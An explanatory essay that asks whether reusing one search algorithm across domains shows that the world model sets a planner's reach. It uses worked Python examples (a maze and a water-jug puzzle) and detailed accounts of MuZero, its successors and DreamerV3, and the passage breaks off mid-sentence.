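# Reusing one search algorithm across domains, and whether it shows that the world model sets a planner's reach

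## What planners and world models are, and the claim about reach

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by first working out their results. A chess program plans when it examines possible replies before it moves, and a navigation app plans when it compares routes before the driver sets off. Such programs have two parts that engineers can write separately. The world model predicts what follows from an action, and the planner, also called the search, uses those predictions to compare courses of action and pick one.

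Because the two parts are separable, one planner can serve in very different domains. DeepMind's program MuZero used the same tree search for Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. Control engineers reuse one optimisation scheme across many kinds of machinery, and some planning programs read the description of a new domain from a file. One might infer that the model determines what the planner can master, since the search stays the same while the model changes. In debates on AI risk, this inference bears on whether a capable planner with a narrow model would stay narrow. Whether it holds depends on what else changed with the model, so the parts of a planning system need exact definitions first.

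### The parts of a planning system

A state describes how things stand at one moment, and an action is something the system can do in that state. In a maze, the state is a position and the actions are steps to neighbouring squares. *Solving Problems by Searching*, a set of notes on a standard AI textbook, says a search problem also needs an initial state, a test for goal states, a transition model Result(s, a) that returns the state after action a in state s, and a cost for each action. The cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its actions. *Problem Solving as Search*, a textbook section, reduces the task to finding a path through a graph from a start node to a goal node, and notes that the agent can find its sequence of actions before acting in the world.

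The transition model is the simplest kind of world model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, says the term has become ambiguous. Researchers apply it to predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and networks that predict observations and actions together. Even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. But if policies count, the claim that reach depends on the model could never be shown false, because any system that acted well would count as having a good model. A testable claim needs a narrower definition, in which the world model is the part of a system that predicts what follows from an action, whether the next state, the reward or both. A programmer may write this part by hand, as with the rules of chess, or fit it to recorded data.

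The objective is the goal, reward or cost by which the planner ranks plans. Zhu's formal statement separates it from the world model. In environment e, the next state follows a probability distribution p(s' | s, a, e), which the world model estimates. Each task g has its own reward function r_g(s, a), which is the objective. A good agent maximises the expected sum of r_g over time, averaged over many environments and tasks. A planner's reach, the set of domains and tasks in which it can find and carry out good plans, therefore depends on both the world model and the objective. For example, two tasks in the same kitchen share their physics but differ in what counts as success.

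Few planners can follow every plan to its end, so most need an estimate of what lies beyond the last step they examine. A value function supplies it: V(s) estimates how much reward will follow from state s. A planner that looks k steps ahead can score a plan as

score = r_0 + γ·r_1 + … + γ^(k−1)·r_(k−1) + γ^k·V(s_k)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The rewards and the final state s_k come from the model, while the last term comes from the value function. An error of size ε in V shifts the score by γ^k·ε. With γ = 0.99, a search of 5 steps passes on 95% of that error and a search of 500 steps passes on less than 1%. A planner that looks only a short way ahead thus leans heavily on its value function, even when its model is perfect.

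A planner also needs guidance about where to search. With 30 possible actions at each step, there are about 3.5 × 10^29 sequences of 20 steps, too many for any computer to try. A policy prior, which is a learned guess at good actions, determines which branches the search tries first. In classical planning, the branch of AI that works with explicit rules and goals, a heuristic guides the search by estimating the remaining cost to the goal. The A* algorithm, for example, always extends the path with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost.

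### When the planning happens

A system can use its model when it acts or beforehand. In decision-time planning, it searches from the current state, acts, and searches again from the next state. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts MuZero among the notable examples. MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time and favours branches that look good or that it has explored little. Model-predictive control (MPC), common in engineering, uses the model to optimise a short sequence of actions, executes only the first, and repeats the optimisation from the new state.

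In background planning, the system uses the model during training to improve a policy, which later acts without search. DreamerV3, an agent that practises inside its own learned model, works this way. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat background and decision-time planning as different ways to use the same kind of learned model. The choice between them depends partly on how much time the system has to act. A chess program may have minutes for a move, but a controller that must respond in milliseconds does better with a policy worked out in advance.

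Amortised planning stores the results of planning in a network's weights, so that one forward pass replaces the search. Background planning can produce such a network, and so can training one to imitate a search's choices. Control theory has an older, related idea. Zhu recounts that when a system's dynamics are linear and its costs are quadratic, the best controller multiplies the current state by a matrix. Engineers compute that matrix beforehand from the model and the cost function, so the controller does no search while it runs.

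Researchers disagree somewhat about whether planning requires a separate model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of learning from reward, usually define decision-time planning as interaction with an explicit world model, but the paper's own characterisation doesn't require one. This matters for reach because if an agent plans inside a single network, nobody can swap its model for another.

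### One search in two domains

A small program shows what it means to reuse a search. Breadth-first search tries all plans of one move, then all plans of two moves, and so on, and it skips any state that it has already reached. In the programming language Python it takes a dozen lines:

```python
def search(start, successors, is_goal):
    queue = [[start]]              # paths to extend, oldest first
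    seen = {start}
    while queue:
        path = queue.pop(0)
        if is_goal(path[-1]):
            return path
        for state in successors(path[-1]):
            if state not in seen:
                seen.add(state)
                queue.append(path + [state])
    return None                    # no plan exists
```

These lines don't refer to any specific domain. The function `successors` is the world model, because it returns every state that one action can produce, and `is_goal` is the objective.

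The first domain is a maze of four columns and three rows, with the start at S, the goal at G and walls at #:

```
S # G .
. # . .
. . . .
```

A state is a pair (column, row), counted from the top left, so S is (1,1) and G is (3,1).

```python
walls = {(2, 1), (2, 2)}

def maze_successors(s):
    x, y = s
    near = [(x+1, y), (x-1, y), (x, y+1), (x, y-1)]
    return [(a, b) for a, b in near
            if 1 <= a <= 4 and 1 <= b <= 3 and (a, b) not in walls]

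def maze_goal(s):
    return s == (3, 1)
```

The second domain is an old puzzle in which the task is to measure out exactly 4 litres using a tap and two unmarked jugs, one of 3 litres and one of 5. A state is a pair (litres in the small jug, litres in the large jug), and the start is (0,0). There are six actions: fill either jug, empty either jug, or pour one into the other until the first is empty or the second is full.

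```python
def jug_successors(s):
    a, b = s
    p = min(a, 5 - b)              # small into large
    q = min(b, 3 - a)              # large into small
    return [(3, b), (a, 5), (0, b), (a, 0),
            (a - p, b + p), (a + q, b - q)]

def jug_goal(s):
    return 4 in s
```

The search spreads outward through both domains in the same way:

| Moves from the start | Maze squares first reached | Jug states first reached |
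|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,1) | (0,0) |
| 1 | (1,2) | (3,0), (0,5) |
| 2 | (1,3) | (3,5), (0,3), (3,2) |
| 3 | (2,3) | (3,3), (0,2) |
| 4 | (3,3) | (1,5), (2,0) |
| 5 | (4,3), (3,2) | (1,0), (2,5) |
| 6 | (4,2), **(3,1)** | (0,1), **(3,4)** |

The plan in each domain has six moves. In the maze, the path runs down the left side, along the bottom and up to G. With the jugs, the plan is to fill the large jug (0,5), pour from it into the small one (3,2), empty the small one (0,2), pour the remaining 2 litres across (2,0), fill the large jug again (2,5), and top up the small one, which has room for 1 litre. That leaves 4 litres in the large jug. *Search for AIMA 4th edition*, a notebook of teaching code for the same textbook, applies this design to road maps, grids, sliding-tile puzzles and jugs. Each new domain supplies its own actions and results, while the search functions stay the same.

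Small changes to the example show that either the model or the search can make the planner fail. If the model omits the wall at (2,1) in the real maze, the search returns a plan of two steps to the right, the first of which hits the wall. The error is in the model, so no improvement to the search would help. If the wall is restored to the model but the search is limited to plans of five moves, it fails both in the maze and with the jugs, although both models are exact.

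The objective matters too. In one of the notebook's puzzles the jugs hold 2, 16 and 32 litres, each starts with 1 litre, and the goal is 13 litres. The shortest plan has 4 moves and draws 15 litres from the tap. A variant uses the same model, with identical jugs and actions, but minimises the water drawn instead of the number of moves. Its best plan draws 10 litres and takes 15 moves.

### From reuse to reach

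In its plainest form the argument about reach has three premises:

1. The search procedure stayed the same across several domains.
2. The world model changed from one domain to the next.
3. The system mastered each domain.

From these it concludes that the world model sets the planner's reach.

The conclusion can be false even if all the premises are true. The premises don't establish that only the model changed, and even in the toy example the goal test changed too. They also describe only successes, which share the same search code and, for learning systems, the same training procedure. Someone could therefore cite the same record as evidence that a good search or a good training procedure gives a system its breadth. Crediting the model also requires cases where the system failed because its model was inadequate.

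The conclusion also runs together four claims that need different evidence.

The portability claim is that the same search code runs with any model that has the right form. The maze and the jugs are a small example. A domain that required engineers to rewrite the search would be evidence against the claim. The requirement about form excludes some domains. Breadth-first search, for example, needs a finite list of successors, which a robot arm that can move by any fraction of a degree does not provide. The claim also doesn't cover the quality of the results, since a search can run in a domain without finding anything good there.

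The attribution claim, which is stronger, is that differences in what a planner can master come from its model and not from its other parts. An experiment would support this claim if replacing only the model changed what the planner could master. It would count against the claim if changing the value function, policy prior or search budget changed mastery just as much while the model stayed fixed. The limit of five moves is a small example of this second result.

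The sufficiency claim is that a broader or better model is enough to extend a planner's reach. Evidence for it would be a planner that succeeds in domains where it had failed, after receiving a better model and no other change. A planner that fails even with a perfect model would be evidence against it. The sliding-tile puzzle already rules out the most literal form of the claim. Tiles move one at a time into a single gap, and half of all arrangements are reachable from any starting position. A 3 × 3 board has 181,440 reachable arrangements, which breadth-first search handles easily. A 5 × 5 board has about 7.8 × 10^24, and a computer that checked ten million a second would need some 25 billion years to visit them all. The model of the larger board is just as exact and hardly longer to write, but the planner lacks guidance, such as a good heuristic. The open question is therefore how far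 a better model helps a planner that already has reasonable guidance and a realistic amount of computing.

The confinement claim is that a planner whose model covers only one domain stays confined to that domain. With `jug_successors` as its model, the search can only return sequences of jug states, so no change to the goal test will produce a route through the maze. Confinement holds in this case because the model is fixed and the search builds every plan from it. The claim would fail for a system that widened its model by continuing to learn, or that had a policy able to act well where the model was useless. It would not apply to a model that was trained on one domain but had learned regularities that hold in others, since that model would cover more than one domain. Either the confinement claim or the sufficiency claim could be true without the other, because sufficiency concerns what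 a broad model achieves and confinement concerns what a narrow one prevents.

### What else can change with the model

When a system moves from one domain to another, its builders may change several things together with the model, or training may change them:

- the objective, since a new domain usually brings a new goal, reward or cost;
- the value function or heuristic, which may come from fresh training or from a programmer;
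- the policy prior, which a learning system fits to each domain's good moves;
- settings such as search depth, number of simulations, planning horizon and learning rate;
- the architecture, including the part that turns camera images or board positions into an internal state;
- the training data, in amount and in variety;
- the computing power spent on training and on each decision.

Such a change is easy to miss in the notebook. The A* function is identical for every domain, so a reader who saw only the search code might conclude that only the model had changed. But each domain's definition can include its own heuristic. Road maps use straight-line distance, and the sliding-tile puzzle uses the total distance of the tiles from their proper places. The jug problem has no heuristic, so the search uses zero.

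Whether a heuristic counts as part of the reusable planner depends on where it comes from. In the small maze, ignoring the walls gives an estimated distance of 2 from S to G, while the true distance is 6. A fixed rule, "drop some constraints and solve the easier problem", can produce such estimates automatically from any suitable model. A heuristic produced this way adds no new information about the domain, so it is fair to count it as part of the planner. A heuristic that a person wrote for one domain, or a value function that a network learned from millions of games, adds knowledge that did not come from the search code and may have taken a lot of work or computation to acquire.

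If several parts of a system change at once, the outcome does not show which change was responsible. Suppose a system moves from chess to Go with a new model and a new value function, and wins at Go only if it has both. Installing the Go model achieves nothing if the system still has the old value function, but takes it from failure to mastery if the Go value function is already in place. The model's apparent contribution therefore depends on the order of the changes, although the final system wins at Go either way. The system would also win if the value function accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Only tests of the missing combinations, such as a Go system with a good value function and a deliberately damaged model, can distinguish these cases.

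Those combinations are hard to obtain by comparing domains, because a chess model makes no predictions about a Go board. A fair test usually has to stay within one domain and vary the model's quality while keeping the other parts fixed. This is difficult if the planner learned its value function by training with the model, because a worse model then also produces a worse value function. Replacing the model only after training avoids this problem, but it measures only what the model contributes when the planner acts, not what it contributed to learning.

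### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on reach comes from fields that use different methods, and a result that strongly supports one claim may be irrelevant to another. Planning competitions give every program the same, exact domain description, so differences in their scores must come from something other than the model. Game-playing benchmarks don't hold the model constant, but they can include learned models, which competitions based on hand-written domain files leave out.

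| Kind of evidence | What it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One algorithm on many benchmarks | Portability | Training usually changes the model, value function and policy together |
| Industrial use | Portability outside the laboratory | Engineers adjust costs, constraints and settings for each site |
| Planning competitions | Portability, and sufficiency when the model is exact | People write the models, and the domains suit the format |
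| Experiments that alter one part | Attribution, and sufficiency when only the model improves | Results may hold only for the system and tasks in the experiment |
| Systems that act without search | Whether wide reach needs a search or a separate model | A network may carry out something like planning internally |
| Mathematical theory | What a model of given accuracy can guarantee | Proofs depend on assumptions that real systems may violate |
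| Studies of training data | Sufficiency and confinement for learned models | Broader data may improve the policy and value function as well |

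## MuZero's search in Go, chess, shogi and Atari

MuZero is the best-known example of one search algorithm that works in very different domains. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a successor to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that played Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the exact rules of each game, but MuZero learns a world model from play, so its search could also run in Atari video games, where the agent receives only the picture on the screen.

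AlphaZero used the rules to compute the position after each move, list the legal moves at every node of the tree, and score lines of play that reached the end of the game. MuZero replaces all three uses with learned predictions, except that it still rules out illegal moves at the root of the tree, where it can query the real game. Deeper in the tree, it may search illegal moves or continue past the end of the game, and it relies on training to make such branches harmless.

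### The three learned functions

MuZero's neural network has three parts.

- The representation function h turns the observations so far into an internal state: s_0 = h(o_1, …, o_t).
- The dynamics function g takes an internal state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next internal state: r_k, s_k = g(s_(k−1), a_k).
- The prediction function f takes an internal state and returns a policy prior and a value: p_k, v_k = f(s_k).

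Training doesn't require MuZero's internal state to resemble a Go board or an Atari screen. Researchers call such a model value-equivalent because it must predict rewards and values correctly but need not reproduce observations. In Atari, this means the network doesn't have to predict thousands of pixels that have no effect on the score.

Schrittwieser and colleagues call h, g and f together "the model". On the narrower definition, the world model consists of h and g, while f supplies the policy prior and the value function. The difference matters for the attribution claim because giving MuZero a new "model" for each game, in the broader sense, also gives it a new policy prior and a new value function.

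### How the search chooses a move

Before each move, MuZero runs a fixed number of simulations, 800 in board games and 50 in Atari. Every simulation starts at the root of the tree and has three stages.

The first stage is selection. At each node s that is already in the tree, the search takes the action a with the highest value of

Q̄(s,a) + P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)) · [c_1 + log((N(s) + c_2 + 1) / c_2)]

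N(s,a) is the number of earlier simulations that took action a from s, and N(s) is the sum of those counts over all actions. P(s,a) is the policy prior. Q̄(s,a) is the average result of action a so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. This rule, known as pUCT, adds a bonus to each action's average. The bonus is large when the prior favours the action and shrinks as the search explores that action. The constants are c_1 = 1.25 and c_2 = 19,652, so the last bracket grows only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations.

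Suppose ten simulations have passed through a node with three actions:

| Action | Prior P | Visits N | Average Q̄ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.20 | **0.90** |
| C | 0.3 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The search takes B next because its single visit went well, even though it has the lowest prior. If further visits go badly, B's average will fall and the search will return to A.

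The second stage, expansion, begins when selection reaches an action that the search has not yet tried from that node. The search calls g once to get the reward and the new internal state, and f once to get the new state's prior and value. It then adds the new node to the tree, without ever playing the game to its end.

The third stage is backup. For every action on the path, the search computes G, the sum of the discounted rewards up to the new node and that node's discounted value. This is the usual score for a planner that looks a few steps ahead. In an Atari game with γ = 0.997, if the new node is worth 10 and the two steps leading to it give rewards of 1 and 0, then G for the first step is 1 + 0 + 0.997² × 10 = 10.94. If that action averaged 8 over four earlier visits, its new average is (4 × 8 + 10.94) / 5 = 8.59. When the simulations run out, MuZero picks its real move from the visit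 counts at the root, so the action the search visited most is the most likely choice.

The scale of the averages would cause trouble if nobody corrected it. In a board game a result lies between a loss and a win, but Atari scores range from single digits to hundreds of thousands. If two actions had raw averages of 4,000 and 4,100, a bonus of about 0.3 would make no difference, and the search would ignore both the prior and the need to explore. A programmer could divide by the highest possible score, but that would put a game-specific constant into the search. MuZero instead uses the smallest and largest averages anywhere in the current tree:

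Q̄ = (Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min)

MuZero uses min-max scaling to put the average values in its search tree on a scale from 0 to 1. If the averages run from 3,900 to 4,100, two actions averaging 4,000 and 4,100 get 0.5 and 1, a difference small enough for the exploration bonus to affect which one the search selects. This scaling lets the same selection rule work in Pong, where the best score is 21, and in Atlantis, where MuZero scored 1.7 million.

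### How the search trains the network

MuZero learns from games that it plays itself, in the real environment, with this search. A training step takes a position from a stored game, computes s_0 with h, and then applies g for K = 5 steps, using the actions that MuZero actually played. At each step it compares the network's predictions with what happened later in that game:

loss = Σ (k = 0 to 5) [ l_r(u_(t+k), r_k) + l_v(z_(t+k), v_k) + l_p(π_(t+k), p_k) ] + c·‖θ‖²

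The first term compares the predicted reward with the observed reward u. The second compares the predicted value with a target z. In board games, z is the final result, and in Atari it is a sum of ten discounted rewards plus a later value estimate. The third compares the predicted policy with π, the distribution of visit counts from the search at that position. The last term penalizes large network weights θ.

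The policy term trains the network to imitate the search, which usually chooses better actions than the prior alone, so later searches start from a better prior. The network's weights thus come to store some of the results of planning. All three functions learn together from one loss, so a better search also changes the world model, through both the training targets and the positions that MuZero visits.

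### The results of 2019

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi at 800 simulations per move. In Go it was slightly stronger, although its network did less computation at each node (16 blocks of layers against 20).

Schrittwieser and colleagues report human-normalised scores on the standard benchmark of 57 Atari games, where 0% is the score from random play and 100% is a human tester's score. MuZero's median was 2,041% and its mean 4,999%. The previous best agent, R2D2, which learns without a world model, had a median of 1,921% and a mean of 4,025%. MuZero beat R2D2 on 42 of the 57 games after training on about half as many frames (20 billion against 37.5 billion).

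A few extreme games inflate the mean. The human tester scored 30 in Breakout and MuZero 864, which counts as 2,999%, and three games with scores above 25,000% account for more than a quarter of the total. The six games where MuZero fell short of the human tester are better evidence about reach: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Skiing, Solaris and Venture. In Skiing and Solaris it did worse than random play. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753. Random play also scores 0 there, so an agent that starts with roughly random moves gets almost no reward to learn from. If that is the explanation, the shortfall came from the data the agent collected, not from the search rule or the form of the model.

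*Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's performance in Atari with an agent that learns a model in training but acts directly from its policy network, with no deep search. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Leela Chess Zero, an open reconstruction of AlphaZero, won the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019. Soon afterwards, all the top-rated classical chess engines replaced their traditional evaluation functions with small neural networks. They kept their own search and the exact rules, so in their case the improvement came from a better value function.

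### What stayed fixed and what changed

MuZero uses the same search and most of the same network design for the board games and Atari, though the appendices to its paper list many differences.

| Part of the system | Go, chess, shogi | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Search stages and pUCT constants | Same | Same |
| Steps unrolled in training | 5 | 5 |
| Length of training | 1 million batches | 1 million batches |
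| Simulations per move | 800 | 50 |
| Discount γ | 1 | 0.997 |
| Loss for values | Squared error | Cross-entropy over 601 score categories |
| Loss for rewards | None, since only the final result counts | Cross-entropy over 601 score categories |
| Value target | Final result of the game | Ten steps of reward plus a later value estimate |
| Input | Last 8 positions (100 in chess) | Last 32 frames and the actions that led to them |
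| Internal state | Grid the size of the board | 6 × 6 grid after downsampling |
| Batch size | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Exploration in training | Draws only the opening moves by visit count | Draws every move by visit count, with less randomness as training goes on |
| Choice of stored positions | Uniform | Favours positions with large value errors |
| Processors for training and for self-play | 16 and 1,000 | 8 and 32 |

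Choosing most of these settings requires no skill at the game. The developers took γ = 0.997 from R2D2, and a person could choose it without ever having played Ms. Pacman. The number of simulations mattered little in Atari. A few choices do rely on knowledge of the domain. The chess network takes 100 past positions as input because the developers wanted it to predict draws correctly, and a draw can depend on moves made long before.

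The developers trained a separate network for each of the 60 games, each with its own world model, policy prior and value function, which was a larger change than those listed in the table. The Go network's value function was trained through self-play on a thousand processors.

### How play improves with more search

If MuZero's play depends mainly on its search and model, longer searches should improve it. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this in Go by giving the trained AlphaZero and MuZero up to 10 seconds per move, compared with about 0.1 seconds in training. Both programs improved steadily with more time, and MuZero kept level with AlphaZero throughout, although it searched with learned predictions and AlphaZero used the exact rules. Their policy and value networks also differed, so the test compared whole systems. Still, a search a hundred times longer than in training would have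 had many chances to encounter any serious errors in the learned model.

In Atari, by contrast, the average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, levelled off, and then declined a little. MuZero still played well with a single simulation, which means choosing moves from the policy network alone. The developers suggest that the Atari models were less accurate than the Go model, and also that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. A better model would extend the planner's reach if model errors limit the search, but it would add little at the moment of acting if the policy already contains what the search would find. The scaling curves are compatible with both explanations.

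*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with smaller networks on five games. Strength kept rising with more simulations in 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row). In Pong, strength stayed flat because the agent already had close to the maximum score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, it fell once the search used thousands of simulations, possibly because the model's errors build up along deep branches. Training covers only five steps ahead, but the paper reports that a search of 50 simulations in Pong already reaches an average depth of about 15.

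At a depth of 15 steps, the search still depends heavily on its value function, because discounting removes only about 4% of an error in the final value in Atari and none in the board games. Averaging over many nodes can cancel some of the error, but an accurate dynamics function g cannot make up for consistent errors in the value function for a particular kind of position.

Search during training had a clearer effect in Atari than search during play. On Ms. Pacman, the developers trained networks with different numbers of simulations per move, then tested them all at 50. Training with only 6 simulations per move, fewer than the game's 8 possible actions, still produced an effective policy, but networks trained with more search learned faster and scored much higher.

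### Where the search itself sets limits

The original MuZero could not handle some domains, whatever model it had. Its search lists every possible action when it adds a node, so the set of actions has to be finite and fairly small. Its dynamics function returns only one next state, so the search cannot represent a roll of the dice. The developers also say that their method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker, where a good move depends on cards the player cannot see. Researchers later removed some of these restrictions, but each time they had to change the search.

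#### Too many actions

A simulated humanoid in a common robotics benchmark has 21 joints to control. Even with only three settings per joint, it would have about 10 billion possible actions at every step, and real joints move continuously. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore built Sampled MuZero (*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, 2021), which draws K actions from the policy network at each new node and searches only among those.

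Sampling requires a correction to pUCT. An action with a high prior under the policy network is already more likely to be sampled, so using that prior to raise its exploration bonus as well would count it twice. Sampled MuZero replaces the prior π with one proportional to (β̂/β)·π, where β is the distribution it samples from and β̂ is each action's share of the K samples. When it samples from the policy itself, β equals π, so the new prior is β̂. In a continuous space, where no two samples coincide, every sampled action gets the same prior and the search chooses among them by value. Hubert and colleagues prove that the result approaches that of a search over all actions as K grows, and they found the corrected prior much more robust in practice than the uncorrected one.

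Small samples were enough. In full-size Go, with 362 possible moves, K = 50 came close to the strength of the full search. In Ms. Pacman, with 18 actions, K = 3 nearly matched it, though K = 2 failed. The method also learned to control the 21-joint humanoid from camera images, and a more complex body with 56 action dimensions. These tasks also required other changes. The researchers replaced the image-processing layers with fully connected ones when the inputs were lists of numbers, and added a memory component when states were partly hidden.

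One benchmark adds delays, noise and missing observations to such control tasks. On its humanoid task, Sampled MuZero scored 289 at the easy level, 109 at the medium level and about 1 at the hard level, where its rivals did no better. Sampled MuZero still used deterministic transitions, but we can't tell from these scores whether that caused the drop.

#### Chance

A deterministic model can mislead a planner even when it fits the data perfectly. Suppose a player can pay 0.6 to draw a card, and half the cards are good. After looking at the card, the player may bet or fold. A bet wins 1 on a good card and loses 1 on a bad one, and folding yields 0. A sensible player bets only on good cards, so drawing is worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and the player should decline. But in records of sensible play, every bet won, so a model that predicts from the sequence of actions alone will learn that "draw, then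 bet" wins 1. The search treats betting as a choice it can make before seeing the card, so it values drawing at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and pays for the card.

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyzes this bias in MuZero. The researchers found that MuZero still performed surprisingly well in random environments, and they examined its search trees to find out why. The policy prior often steers the search away from the misleading branch. The value estimate made right after the first action is also correct, and it loses its weight in the average only after many simulations. The policy prior and the value function therefore compensated for a defect in the world model.

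Stochastic MuZero models chance directly by splitting each step in two. The action leads to an "afterstate", the situation before chance has acted, and a chance outcome then leads to the next state. In 2048, a puzzle in which numbered tiles slide across a grid, the afterstate is the grid after the slide and the chance outcome is the new tile that appears. The search tree alternates between nodes where the agent chooses an action and nodes where the search samples an outcome from predicted probabilities. In the card game, it would average over good and bad cards and value the draw at −0.1.

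*On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) describes the network, which has five functions, two more than MuZero. The additional two compute the afterstate and predict its value and the probabilities of the chance outcomes. The network also learns which outcomes to distinguish by sorting its observations into a fixed list of codes. Ozair, Li and colleagues had already used similar learned codes in a tree search for random and partly hidden environments in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021).

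*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022) reports that Stochastic MuZero matched or exceeded the best results in 2048 and backgammon and played Go as well as standard MuZero. In 2048 it averaged about 510,000 points, comparable to other learning programs. The Go result matters for portability because the broader search lost nothing in a domain without chance. The extra generality may be a disadvantage elsewhere, since chance nodes add branches and a fixed number of simulations then searches less deeply.

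#### Few simulations

With few simulations, MuZero's original search can play worse than its own policy network. Danihelka and colleagues illustrate the problem with three actions worth 0, 0 and 1, to which the policy network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Choosing actions with those probabilities earns 0.2 on average. A search that spends its only two simulations on the two most probable actions never tries the third and earns 0, so training the network to imitate that search makes the network worse.

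They instead draw the candidates at random, without repeats. In the example, two such draws include the third action about 49% of the time, so a player who then takes the best candidate earns about 0.49 on average. The full method, Gumbel MuZero, samples without repeats by adding noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each action's prior probability and keeping the actions with the highest sums. It then eliminates candidates in rounds. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, it runs four rounds of 50 simulations. Each candidate gets about 3 simulations in the first round, the best 8 get about 6 each, the best 4 about 12, and the last 2 get 25. The final choice combines the noise, the prior and the value found by the search. The researchers prove that this choice is on average at least as good as the prior if the values are correct.

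Gumbel MuZero matched the best results in Go, chess and Atari, and it clearly outperformed the older search when there were few simulations per move. The 9×9 Go experiments included agents trained with as few as 2. The older search already worked well with many simulations.

#### Successors

Since then researchers have combined these changes. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses a search with both chance nodes and Gumbel selection. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) combines Gumbel selection with sampled actions, and notes that the guarantee of improvement depends on reliable value estimates. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026), which tests Gumbel search in chess and 9×9 Go at several simulation budgets, still describes reward and transition models as usually deterministic. Seven years after MuZero, researchers are still revising the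 search, and they choose a version to suit the domain.

### Which claims this evidence supports

MuZero's record is good evidence that one search algorithm can be reused within a certain class of domains. The same search, with the same constants, ran in 60 games, from Go to Pong, and min-max scaling removed the most obvious need for manual tuning. Outside that class, the claim holds only if "the same search" is defined more loosely. Sampled and Stochastic MuZero keep the tree, the averaging and the training loop, but handling a continuous robot arm or backgammon required rewriting part of the code.

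MuZero's record is weak evidence that the world model sets a planner's reach, because each new game brought a new value function, policy prior and data along with the new model. The Gumbel experiments are evidence against it. Play at small search budgets became much stronger after changes to how the search picks actions and what the policy learns from the search, while the design of the world model stayed the same.

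None of these experiments tested whether a better model is enough on its own to extend a planner's reach. A test would take an agent that had failed, for instance in Montezuma's Revenge, and improve only its model. The closest comparison is in Go, where exact rules gave AlphaZero no advantage over MuZero's learned model, but both programs had already mastered that game.

The results are also not evidence about whether the world model confines the planner, because each network learned and played only one game, and its outputs fitted no other. The Go network, for example, assigns probabilities to 362 Go moves and cannot represent a chess move.

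## DreamerV3's fixed settings and its lack of search when acting

MuZero's developers changed many settings between the board games and Atari. DreamerV3 avoids much of this tuning. Its developers used one set of hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training starts, for over 150 tasks, including robot control, Atari and Minecraft. DreamerV3 learns a world model for each task, but it does no search when it acts. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) states that it samples each action from a policy network "without lookahead planning". During training, the world model generates short imagined trajectories, and the policy network learns from them. The developers therefore reuse a training method across domains, not a planner that needs only a new world model for each one.

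### Learning the world model

DreamerV3 has three networks that learn at the same time: the world model, a critic (its value function) and an actor (its policy). The world model is a recurrent state-space model, which combines a running memory h with a random code z for the current situation. It has these parts:

- The sequence model updates the memory: h_t = f(h_(t−1), z_(t−1), a_(t−1)).
- The encoder draws a code from the memory and the current observation x: z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t).
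- The dynamics predictor guesses the code from the memory alone: ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t).
- Three more networks use h_t and z_t to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the observation itself.

Imagined trajectories have no observations, so DreamerV3 uses the dynamics predictor's output in place of the encoder's code. This output is a random sample, so its world model, unlike the original MuZero's, can represent chance.

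Training minimises L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1·L_rep. L_pred penalises errors in the predicted reward, continuation and observation. The other two terms measure the mismatch between the encoder's distribution q and the dynamics predictor's distribution p. L_dyn moves p towards q, and L_rep moves q towards p, which makes the codes easier to predict.

The encoder could make its codes perfectly predictable by leaving out all information about the observation. A technique called free bits guards against this by counting any mismatch below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) as exactly 1 nat. A mismatch of 0.8 nats therefore produces no training signal, and training concentrates on L_pred. Earlier world models needed a large weight on L_rep for detailed 3D scenes and a small one for games in which a single pixel may matter. With free bits, Hafner and colleagues could keep the weight at 0.1 everywhere.

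### Practising on imagined trajectories

Each imagined trajectory starts from a state in recorded play and runs for about 16 steps. The actor picks the actions, and the world model supplies the states and rewards that follow. Working backwards from the last state, the algorithm then computes a λ-return for each step:

R_t = r_t + γ·c_t·[(1 − λ)·v_(t+1) + λ·R_(t+1)], with R_T = v_T

Here v is the critic's estimate, c_t is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, γ is 0.997 and λ is 0.95. With λ = 0, the return would use the critic's estimate after a single step, and with λ = 1 it would add up all the imagined rewards and use the estimate only at the end.

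The critic learns to predict these returns, which, as in any short lookahead, depend heavily on the critic's own estimates. If the critic overrates every state by the same amount, about 97% of that error passes into the return for the first state of a 16-step trajectory. In Minecraft the agent acts 20 times a second, so 16 steps cover only 0.8 seconds of play.

The actor minimises

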